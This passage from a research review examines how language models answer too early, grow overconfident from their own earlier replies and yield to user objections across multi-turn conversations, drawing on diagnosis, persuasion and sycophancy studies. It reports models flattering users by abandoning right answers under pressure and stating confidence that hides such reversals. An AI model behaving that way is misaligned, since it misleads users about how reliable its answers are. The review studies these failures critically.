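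Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) either named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the researchers searched for matching text and could have missed unusual phrasings. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged such remarks.

The hedging figures are the study's evidence of overconfidence. Across both versions of the questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging was a weak guide to which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of only 0.56. The models did hedge slightly more when the subject was missing. The published rates imply that they hedged about 14% of all answers, right or wrong, to complete questions and 22% of those to incomplete ones.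 This increase of 8 percentage points is smaller than the 13-point rise in errors, and nearly four in five answers to incomplete questions still had no hedge. However, an unhedged answer does not state a probability, so the study's results cannot establish how large the gap between confidence and accuracy was.

Almost all of the 33.7% comes from a later correction. The two raters had at first marked requests for clarification as answers, usually as wrong answers. A review done with the help of an AI system then reclassified 238 replies to incomplete questions as abstentions, in line with the study's own rules. The original ratings show how easily a test can count the best available reply as a mistake.

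*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on two commercial models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, in a situation similar to the one studied by Sadi and colleagues, who tested no commercial models. A helper tells the model to place a piece, but the description may fit more than one piece. Both GPT models asked for clarification so rarely that the researchers could not tell whether they asked more often when the description was ambiguous. Generic hedges made up less than 1% of every model's responses.

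### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In these tests the model never receives the missing subject. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens when the information arrives late. They used 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. They divided each instruction into pieces, and a language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn. One problem opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

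Researchers tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each instruction in each of three forms: the original, split into pieces and listed in one message, and split into pieces and sent one at a time. With the list, models kept 95% of their original score on average, so the pieces contained nearly everything they needed. When the pieces came one at a time, models kept only 61%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0 to 46.0 out of 100 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic.

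Most of the drop in scores came from inconsistency. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but their success depended heavily on how the conversation happened to go.

The scoring was generous. Except on the two tasks without a single right answer, the simulation checked every attempt and ended in success as soon as one was right, so a wrong early answer cost nothing by itself. A model lost points only if it also failed to reach the right answer later. For code and arithmetic, the researchers grouped the conversations by how far along they were when the first attempt came:

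| First attempt came in this part of the conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

The trend fits the idea that early guesses make later answers worse, but does not prove it. The researchers did not control when a model answered, and models may wait more often on problems they handle well. The stopping rule could also create part of the trend. A right answer ended the conversation, so if the researchers counted only the turns that took place, every right first attempt would fall in the last fifth. On the other four tasks, the models usually answered at the first turn, so early and late first attempts could not be compared.

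Laban and Hayashi found that models answer early and end up less accurate, but they did not measure how confident the models were.

Newer models have the same problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the test on the four tasks with clear right answers and presented the pieces in a natural order. GPT-5.2 fell from an average of 91% to 48.5%, below the much older GPT-4o-mini, which scored 53.6% on the same conversations. (The paper gives GPT-5.2's first average as 92.7%, which does not match its scores for the four tasks.) DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before it replies, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) also finds that longer reasoning does little to stop models from acting before a required condition is met.

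The size of the loss depends on the task and the comparison. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models, mostly open but including GPT-5.6 Luna, on factual questions that require several linked facts. Piece-by-piece delivery lowered the average score by 17% when the models answered from memory and by 11.7% when they could read retrieved passages. In *SCB* (2026), a test of voice systems, GPT-4o Realtime got 76.6% right with piece-by-piece delivery, below its 81.6% when the pieces came in one message but above its 70.0% on the original wording.

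### Diagnoses from partial evidence

The best test of timing comes from medicine, because the researchers controlled when the model saw the question. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test called MINT from 1,035 cases in medical exams and teaching collections. They divided each case into pieces such as the patient's age, symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results. In one version, the model saw the question and answer options first, then received the evidence piece by piece. At each turn it could wait, answer or change its answer, and the prompt included an instruction to wait if the information was insufficient. In the other version, the question came after all the evidence.

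The table gives results for some of the 11 models on the 600 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The first-answer and final-answer columns count only the cases in which the model committed to an answer.

| Model | Whole case at once | First answer | Final answer | Never answered | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 1.3% | 94.8% |
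| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 21.7% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 0.2% | 86.0% |
| Med42 70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.3% | 36.2% | 29.8% | 27.2% | 50.2% |

GPT-5-mini's first answer was wrong in 23.5% of cases. The model later corrected 85% of those errors, and it changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7% of cases. Fang and colleagues call this self-correction, but the model changed its answers as new evidence came in, as a good diagnostician should, and did not find its mistakes by thinking again.

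Fang and colleagues report that more than 55% of answers came within the first two turns, though that figure appears to come from an analysis of GPT-5-mini alone, with cases divided into 4 to 16 turns. Models differed greatly in how early they answered. In cases with nine turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered at turn 6.5 on average and GPT-5-mini at turn 3.7. Med42 70B, a model tuned for medicine, always answered at turn 1. Across all cases, Med42 70B answered 99.9% of the time after seeing only the question and the options, before it had any facts about the patient.

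Waiting can also lower a model's overall accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most accurate first answers in the table, but in 21.7% of cases it never answered, even after all the evidence had arrived. If those cases count as failures, it got about 73% of all cases right, compared with 91.2% when the question came last.

Asking the question last improved accuracy by 20 percentage points on average over the models' first answers. Most of that gain is unsurprising, because the first answers were based on only part of the evidence. A fairer comparison uses the models' final answers from the version with the question first. By that measure, GPT-5-mini gains almost nothing from the delay, while Med42 70B's accuracy rises from 68.3% to 79.0%. Answering early seems to have made Med42 70B less accurate even after it received the remaining evidence. Fang and colleagues describe delaying the question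 as a tool for analysis, not a practical remedy, since patients usually begin with the question.

Laboratory results seemed to prompt models to answer. Fang and colleagues moved the same results to different points in ten-turn cases and recorded when GPT-5-mini first answered. It first answered at the turn containing the results in 75.0% of cases when they appeared at turn 2, 13.9% when they appeared at turn 5, and 8.3% when they appeared at turn 10. Some of that decline is inevitable because the model had already answered many cases by turn 5. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 36 cases.

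Moving the laboratory results changed the timing of the first answer much more than its accuracy. In the 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.8% of the time when the results came early, 77.6% when they came in the middle and 77.1% when they came late. According to the paper, placing the results later would prevent an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%. But that figure matches the difference in accuracy between Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answers and its answers when the question came last, and the results came late in both conditions. The drop therefore seems to reflect the timing of the question rather than the placement of the results.

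The prompt required a confidence number at every turn, but the paper reports none of them, so MINT does not measure overconfidence. Nearly a quarter of GPT-5-mini's first answers were wrong, so if it had given them 77% confidence, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated. But the prompt told it to wait when the information was insufficient, so each answer implied a judgment that the evidence was enough. That judgment was often too generous, since only about 5% of answers were wrong once the whole case was available.

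### Why some models recover and others do not

GPT-5-mini recovered from most of its early errors in MINT, while GPT-5.2 failed on about half of the tasks that Liu and colleagues set it. A difference in general ability probably does not explain this, since GPT-5.2 is newer and did very well with complete instructions. Longer conversations also do not always make answers worse, since accuracy in the clue games did not fall over the turns.

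The kind of answer probably affects how much a model loses by answering early. In MINT, changing a diagnosis means choosing a different option, but a model that has written a database query around a wrong assumption has to find every part that depends on it. In Laban and Hayashi's results, giving the information piece by piece lowered the average score across all 15 models from 88 to 36 on database queries and from 87 to 60 on arithmetic, where the answer is a single number. The loss on arithmetic is still large, so the kind of answer cannot be the whole explanation.

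The two studies also used different prompts. MINT gave the model the choice at every turn to wait or change its answer and allowed no explanation, so the conversation contained little of the model's own text. Laban and Hayashi did not tell their models that more information was coming, and the models often wrote long replies. On five of the six tasks, scores were 10% to 50% higher in the conversations with the shortest replies than in those with the longest.

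Those replies may have kept hurting the model's answers even after all the information had arrived. When the simulated user repeated every piece in one last message, GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation, so repeating the facts recovered only about half of the loss. Showing that the model's own replies caused the rest would require an experiment that removes them but keeps the user's messages.

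Liu and colleagues blame a misunderstanding between user and model. The simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption, so the model can take the next piece of information as approval of its work so far. This is plausible, and such a misunderstanding would matter less in MINT, where the question and the options are fixed. They also argue that larger models and better training alone cannot solve the problem, because the information needed to identify what the user wants is missing. That information is missing only in the early turns, though. By the end the user has supplied all of it, and models do well when they get the same pieces in a single message. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can close most of the gap.

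### When the user acts on the first answer

Later correction helps only if the conversation continues. In these experiments, the model always receives the next piece of evidence, whatever it has just answered, but a patient who has received a diagnosis may see no reason to mention another symptom. For a user who stops at the first answer, GPT-5-mini's error rate on the MedQA cases is 23.5% rather than 5.2%.

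In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), nine models received evidence in stages and could submit a diagnosis at any point, which closed the case. The researchers then took the cases with a wrong early diagnosis and showed the model the evidence up to the point where it was sufficient. The models now gave the correct diagnosis the highest probability in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. They did not see their original diagnosis, so these figures show what they could have concluded had they waited, but not how often they would have withdrawn a diagnosis they had already given.

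Answering early is sometimes reasonable. Liu and colleagues call guessing a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasion. Huang and colleagues cite a medical test in which a model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in 60% to 70% of cases from the incomplete opening information. For GPT-5-mini on MedQA, waiting for all the evidence lowers the chance of a wrong answer by 18.3 percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile if an error does more than about 5.5 times as much harm as the delay (1 / 0.183). A wrong diagnosis is usually far above that threshold, though a wrong first draft of a short program may fall below it.

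Current models do not reliably take that difference into account. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five leading models 500 MedQA questions with the correct option removed. The models still chose one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem, because it encourages models to pick an option. But the models also gave inappropriate answers to 30% of 861 open-ended health questions on average, and to 78% of 191 questions that doctors had written to trip them up. Handler and colleagues counted an answer as inappropriate when it would have been safer to ask, abstain, refuse or refer the person elsewhere. These results show that the models answer too readily, but they don't measure how confident the models were.

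In *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models from 12 families, including Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max, conducted simulated online consultations in which they had to draw out the patient's history themselves. Models that asked more questions tended to make better clinical decisions. They also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements, perhaps because their longer replies contained more medical claims. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show that asking more questions would improve any one of them.

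## How a model's earlier answers become premises for later ones

A guess the model makes at turn 1 is part of the conversation history at turn 2, usually with no sign of how uncertain it was. The model can then build on it as if it were fact.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, describe how Qwen3 4B handles a problem about John, a man who sells planks. The user reveals one fact per turn, and the first error comes from a premature answer, as first errors often do. When the user says that John has an 80-foot tree, the model assumes a cylinder 10 inches across, a figure that isn't in the problem, and calculates a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. The user adds that John can use 80% of the tree, and the model takes 80% of 44.2 to get 35.4. John cuts 4-foot logs, so the model divides 35.4 by the volume of one log and gets 16.3 logs. At five planks per log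 and $1.20 per plank, it concludes that John makes $97.80. The right answer is $96, because 64 usable feet make 16 logs and 80 planks.

The wrong total comes mainly from an arithmetic slip. The model calculated the cylinder's volume as 44.2 cubic feet, when the correct figure is 43.6. Huang and colleagues blame the invented diameter, but the diameter cancels out because a cylinder's volume is proportional to its length. The invented diameter contributed to the error by making a volume calculation necessary. The model wrote "assuming" when it introduced the diameter, but in later steps it treated 44.2 and the numbers derived from it as given. It did not check its work even after getting a result of 16.3 logs. When the researchers removed the model's earlier replies and kept the user's messages, it answered $96.

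### Hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how an earlier answer affects a model's confidence, which the tree problem does not show. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, they either showed a model its own first answer or hid it. Their main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and two-option questions, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They calculated confidence from the model's token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy on separate questions.

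A second prompt then repeated the question, showed either the first answer or "xx" in its place, and added advice from a fictitious language model. The adviser had a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and its advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The researchers tested 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of these conditions. This experiment isn't possible with people, because they remember what they have just answered.

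Blank advice gave the model no new information, so its confidence in its first answer should have stayed the same. When that answer was hidden, confidence stayed the same to within 0.001 on average. When it was visible, confidence was 0.21 too high, and the model never changed its answer. Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

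The advice revealed an error in the other direction. Suppose a model has 0.8 confidence in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

When its earlier answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence in response to opposing advice 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. A drop that large would take its confidence from 0.8 to 0.37 and reverse its decision. Supporting advice moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

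On a two-option question, an ideal reasoner switches to an adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma often switched even when its confidence was well above the adviser's accuracy. When the adviser was right 50% of the time, Gemma switched more than half the time if its confidence was below 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, this threshold was 0.92 and 0.96.

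Other models made the same two errors in different proportions. In the table, the confidence error is the model's final confidence in its first answer minus the ideal figure. It is missing for o1-preview because OpenAI did not provide that model's token probabilities.

| Model | Switched after opposing advice, answer hidden | Switched after opposing advice, answer visible | Confidence error, no advice, answer visible | Confidence error, opposing advice, answer visible |
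|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | +0.21 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | +0.14 | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

Gemma 3 27B looks almost perfect in the last column only because its errors cancel. The visible answer raises its confidence, and opposing advice lowers it too much. For GPT-4o, the advice had much more influence than the visible answer. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and answered with single letters, so the effect could be larger or smaller for current models that write long replies.

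### Estimates after a whole test

In the Carnegie Mellon University study *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to predict their test scores after a few practice questions, then to estimate their scores after the test. They received no feedback on the scored questions, so a chatbot's second estimate could draw only on the questions and its own replies. One test used hand-drawn sketches, another used trivia, and the last used facts about an unnamed university that nobody could look up.

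| Test and participant | Actual score | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (of 20), people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches, ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (of 22), people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Trivia, ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Trivia, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
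| Trivia, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| University (of 30), people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| University, ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| University, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| University, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| University, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini recognized fewer than one sketch in 20 and then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to 14. ChatGPT and Gemini gave higher estimates after every test than before it, although ChatGPT's barely changed on two of them. Claude Haiku lowered its estimate both times and got closer to its true score, and Claude Sonnet's higher estimate on the trivia was also more accurate. The table therefore does not support Bittel's claim, in the university's news account *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. People overcorrected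 on the trivia and ended up underconfident.

The rising estimates fit the finding that a visible answer raises confidence. But Cash and colleagues had no condition that hid the earlier answers, so their study can't show that the answers caused the rise. The chatbots had also rated their confidence in each answer along the way, and the final estimates may reflect those ratings instead.

### Removing the earlier replies

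Laban and Hayashi's experiments did not show how much of the loss from piece-by-piece instructions came from the models' own replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this on the same six kinds of task with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In finished conversations, they replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

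That average is small, but some individual effects are large. Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations in which piece-by-piece delivery had lowered the score, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model rewrite everything after it. Most replacements changed nothing, but 63.7% of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement raised the score. On tasks scored as right or wrong, 48.4% of conversations had a replacement that turned failure into success.

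These percentages probably overstate the harm. The researchers had selected conversations that went badly and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have succeeded if simply rerun. As a check, they reran some Qwen3 14B conversations unchanged, and replacing a reply still helped more on average.

Huang and colleagues studied 350 real conversations, in which users change the subject, ask follow-up questions and correct mistakes. They gave four models either the full history or a shortened one, and used GPT-5 to judge which response was better. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary produced responses about as good as those with the full history, or better, in three of the four models, as did keeping only the latest exchange. Keeping only the user's messages did so in one model, and deleting the whole history did so in none.

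Summaries also made the responses about 25% shorter and less likely to repeat old material. On math problems given in pieces, removing the earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. But removing them made answers to follow-up questions worse. Without their earlier replies, GPT-5.2 won only about 30% of comparisons on these questions and Qwen3 4B about 40%. Removal did little harm to answers to the 36.4% of later messages that made sense on their own.

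Whether a model needs its earlier reply to answer a new message depends on what the user refers to. One user asked for references and later wrote "The second one is not working", which is meaningless without the list. If a user asks for Python instead of Java, the model needs only the user's original request. Predicting automatically when the earlier reply is needed is harder. A classifier that Huang and colleagues trained to do this only weakly predicted the judge's preferences.

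Despite the paper's title, the earlier replies in the main comparison came from the original chat logs, not from the models being tested. When the researchers gave each model its own replies instead, GPT-OSS 20B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model responded better without them, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 4B still responded better with them. Qwen3 4B is the smallest of the four, so size does not explain the difference.

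A strong model can benefit from its history overall and still repeat its mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5, as annotator, found harmful carryover from earlier replies in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses, across 59 of 150 conversations. In one case, a user corrected GPT-5.2's code for a charting library. The model replied "You're right" and fixed the function names, but kept the library paths it had invented one turn earlier.

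### Evidence, consistency or distraction

A model might become more confident when it sees its earlier answer because it treats that answer as evidence. This would count the same evidence twice, since the answer came from information the model already had. Another model's answer would be better evidence, because it might be based on different information. Kumaran and colleagues therefore told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

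Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is driven to be consistent with its own choices. The result counts against the explanation that the model weighs earlier answers as evidence, but the prompt said that the other model's accuracy was unknown and gave no such warning about Gemma's own answers. A model that weighs answers as evidence might have discounted the other model's answer for that reason. Stating the same accuracy for both sources would make a cleaner test. The model may also be consistent without any drive to be, because people usually stand by what they have just said and the model was trained to predict their text.

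Two other experiments rule out simpler explanations. In one, Gemma had to pick the even number from a pair, and the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it was not just copying the answer it was shown. In the other, the prompt listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities, so the model didn't need knowledge from training. It still changed its answer less often when it could see it (17.2% of the time) than when it couldn't (33.2%), so the effect doesn't depend on text in the prompt overriding knowledge from training.

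Distraction is an unlikely explanation for these results, because the visible answer was a single letter. It is more plausible in long conversations, where Li and colleagues tested whether the length of earlier replies was distracting. In 264 conversations, they replaced the original replies with either a single "Acknowledged" or the same word repeated to the original length. Scores rose by 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one, so the harm came from the replies' content and not their length.

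When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated encyclopedia text or code of the same length, all 96 carried-over errors of the three most common kinds disappeared. This is a weaker test, because unrelated text contains no earlier error to repeat. In one response, GPT-5.2 treated the filler as its own work and apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies.

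For short choices, consistency is the best-supported explanation. In longer conversations, the content of earlier replies causes the harm, but the experiments do not show whether it matters that the model wrote them. Presenting the same replies as another assistant's work would test that. Relevant content might also distract the model, for example when old code resembles what the user now wants.

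### Finding the turn that went wrong

Most earlier replies do no harm, so deleting all of them throws away useful work. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method called Loci. After a user rejects the assistant's proposal, Loci estimates which turn the assistant misread.

Suppose a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." but the assistant records "before 6 p.m." It correctly records that the flight should be nonstop and cost less than $300. The user rejects the flight it proposes. For each remaining flight, Loci computes which records would be wrong if the user wanted that flight.

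Say four flights remain, all under $300. Two are nonstop and leave after 6 p.m., one leaves earlier but has a stop, and one leaves after 6 p.m. and has a stop. If each record has a 0.9 chance of being right, a flight that contradicts one record gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and a flight that contradicts two gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The weights add up to 0.252. Each record's score is the share of the weight that belongs to flights it excludes:

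- departure time: (0.081 + 0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252 = 0.68
- nonstop: (0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252 = 0.36
- price: 0

The scores can add up to more than 1 because several records may be wrong. Loci deletes a record with a high score, prompts the user to confirm one with a moderate score, and keeps all the records if every score is low.

Morosini and colleagues first planted errors in games of Twenty Questions. At the highest error rate, the record that Loci ranked first was wrong in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for a simpler method that assumes a single error. At the lowest rate, both figures were about 50%. In games where Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own questions and made its own mistakes, recovery took an average of 8.1 further exchanges with Loci, compared with 20.2 when checking the most recent records first and 41.8 when starting over.

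The researchers also asked Llama to find its own errors. With the same repair procedure, using Loci took 41% fewer exchanges than using Llama's own ranking. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misreadings also distorted Llama's diagnosis, which would fit the consistency explanation. But Llama 3.1 8B may be poor at diagnosing any conversation, and the researchers did not test it on another model's mistakes.

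Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want, and it assumes that the user's wishes stay fixed. Such lists exist for flights and hotels but not for essays or most programs. Loci's advantage over restarting also shrinks when restarting takes little effort. In dialogues about bookings and similar services, Loci took 2.6 exchanges to recover, compared with 3.2 for restarting.

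## How user objections and persuasion change confidence

A user's objection can make a model abandon an answer it would otherwise have kept. The model is overconfident if it then states the new answer with more certainty than its evidence supports, even though giving way may look modest. Suppose a model has 0.8 confidence that the capital of Australia is Canberra, which leaves 0.2 for all other answers combined. The user writes "I think it's Sydney", and the model agrees with 0.8 confidence, although it gave Sydney a probability of at most 0.2 before the objection.

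Only strong evidence could justify that switch. The odds on Sydney have risen from at most 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of at least 16, so the user's message would have to be at least 16 times as likely if Sydney is the capital as if it is not.

### What an objection is worth

A bare objection, with no argument or source, is evidence only if users object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

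odds that the answer is right, after = odds before × P(objection if right) / P(objection if wrong)

Suppose users object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If a model has 0.8 confidence in an answer, the odds that the answer is right are 4 to 1. An objection lowers them to 4 to 3, or a confidence of 0.57, so the model should keep its answer but express less confidence in it. If users object to right and wrong answers equally often, an objection should not change the model's confidence.

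In most experiments, software sends the objection regardless of the model's answer, so the objection gives no evidence about whether the answer is correct, and the model should ideally keep its answer and confidence unchanged. But the model cannot detect that the objection is automatic. Real users probably object more often to wrong answers, so some loss of confidence is reasonable even when the test counts it as an error.

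### The persuasion experiment

Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues asked three small open models questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science exams) and NQ (Google searches), then replied with a message drawn at random from a set that used various persuasive strategies. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) before and after the message, with confidence measured by length-normalized likelihood.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ |
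|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 → 0.264 | 0.073 → 0.216 | 0.241 → 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.241 → 0.334 | 0.121 → 0.242 | 0.341 → 0.495 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102 → 0.155 | 0.150 → 0.211 | 0.224 → 0.262 |

Calibration got worse in all nine cases. Llama's confidence was well above its accuracy at the second turn, and it changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. In 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose, Llama had gone from a right answer to a wrong one, so rising confidence is a poor sign that a revision was an improvement. This percentage excludes conversations in which confidence fell, so it is not a measure of how often Llama was more confident after dropping a right answer.

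The conversation itself seems to have inflated confidence. When Zhang and colleagues scored the later TriviaQA answers as if each were a reply to the original question alone, Llama's ECE stayed between 0.07 and 0.09 over five turns. The answers and their accuracy were the same, so only the history could have raised their likelihood. This may be because a user who argues for an answer puts its words into the text, which makes them easier to predict. Kook and colleagues found that retrieved documents had a similar effect on search agents.

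Other measures can move differently from likelihood after the same message. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) followed four measures through the same conversations with Qwen2.5 7B. After one user message, ECE fell for verbalized confidence, rose for likelihood and barely changed for P(True). Zhang and colleagues, however, found that ECE for verbalized confidence rose, from 0.44 to 0.58 for the same model on TriviaQA. The two studies may disagree because only some of Tran's users argued for wrong answers. Others agreed with the model, asked again or supplied the right answer.

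In Tran's results, when a user got Qwen to abandon a right answer by suggesting a wrong one, P(True) for the model's current answer fell by 0.85 on average. P(True) can't exceed 1, so its average after the change was at most 0.15. Qwen repeated the user's answer while rating it as probably false. By that measure it wasn't overconfident, but a user who reads only the answer can't see the rating.

In current models, too, stated confidence gives little warning that a model has abandoned a right answer. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of spatial and physical reasoning in models that read images, records stated confidence before and after a second turn with assertions from peers. Average confidence went from 0.950 to 0.946 for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.756 to 0.775 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.684 to 0.763 for Claude Sonnet 5. These averages mix answers that the models kept with answers that they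 changed, but a model could still abandon a right answer after three identical assertions and report almost the same confidence as before.

### Users who state their own doubt

A model should give a user's suggestion less weight if the user doubts it. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025) tested this in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* by putting suggestions in the question itself. Some simulated users only suggested an answer, and others added that they were about 20% or 80% sure of it. The tasks were question answering and forecasting how a conversation would end, such as whether a negotiation would produce a deal. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the suggestion was wrong.

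| Task and model | No confidence stated | "80% sure" | "20% sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 49.1 | 47.5 |
| Forecasting, Mistral 7B | 39.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| Forecasting, Mixtral 8x22B | 38.5 | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Forecasting, Qwen2 72B | 21.0 | 20.2 | 17.4 |
| Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.4 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Questions, Mixtral 8x22B | 6.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Questions, Gemma 2 9B | 19.7 | 20.3 | 17.5 |

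Sicilia and colleagues take the smaller losses in the last column as a promising sign that some models respond to hedging. But the effects of the two stated confidence levels never differ by more than 3 points. If there are only two possible outcomes, a user who is 20% sure of one is 80% sure of the other, so a model that accounted for this would move away from the user's suggestion.

Verbal hedges may work better than percentages. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026), 14 open models answered 42,000 factual questions with the user's opinion phrased in 21 ways. "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive phrasing, whether the opinion was right or wrong. "We think" was the most persuasive, and cut average accuracy by 29 points when the opinion was wrong. Attributing the wrong opinion to an unnamed expert had the next largest effect, a drop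 of 16 points. Whether the user claimed to be an expert made a difference of at most 2 points.

Sicilia and colleagues also tested whether suggestions distort estimates of a model's uncertainty. They rescaled the model's raw confidence to fit its accuracy, then compared Brier scores with and without suggestions. In forecasting, wrong suggestions with no stated confidence improved the score by 0.04 to 0.10. They conclude that uncertainty estimates are generally robust to suggestions.

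That conclusion is too favorable, because a Brier score also improves when accuracy moves away from 50%, even if confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Something similar probably happened here. Rescaled token probabilities explained at most 1.4% of the variation in whether answers were right in forecasts with suggestions, and 2.0% to 6.5% on the factual questions.

Estimates got worse when simulated users accurately reported low confidence. When users said they were "20% sure" and were right 20% of the time, the Brier score worsened by 0.015 to 0.019. It improved by up to 0.010 when they said "80% sure" and were right 80% of the time. Adding the user's stated confidence to the rescaling helped, so the raw confidence had not properly reflected it. In a sample of Qwen2 72B's forecasts, only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned that the answer depended on a suggestion.

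### Challenges that keep coming

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, extended the test to eight rounds of objections. They used eight kinds of follow-up, including "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to expertise and a false claim that most people disagree. The user repeated the same message in one experiment and sent all eight in random order in the other. Repeating a message reduced accuracy little further, but varying the messages caused sharp drops for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 Max. Claude had the best initial accuracy of the six models, at 85%, but averaged 63% over the follow-ups. GPT-4o started at 78% and averaged 71%.

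Their consistency score gives early rounds more weight:

score = s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + …

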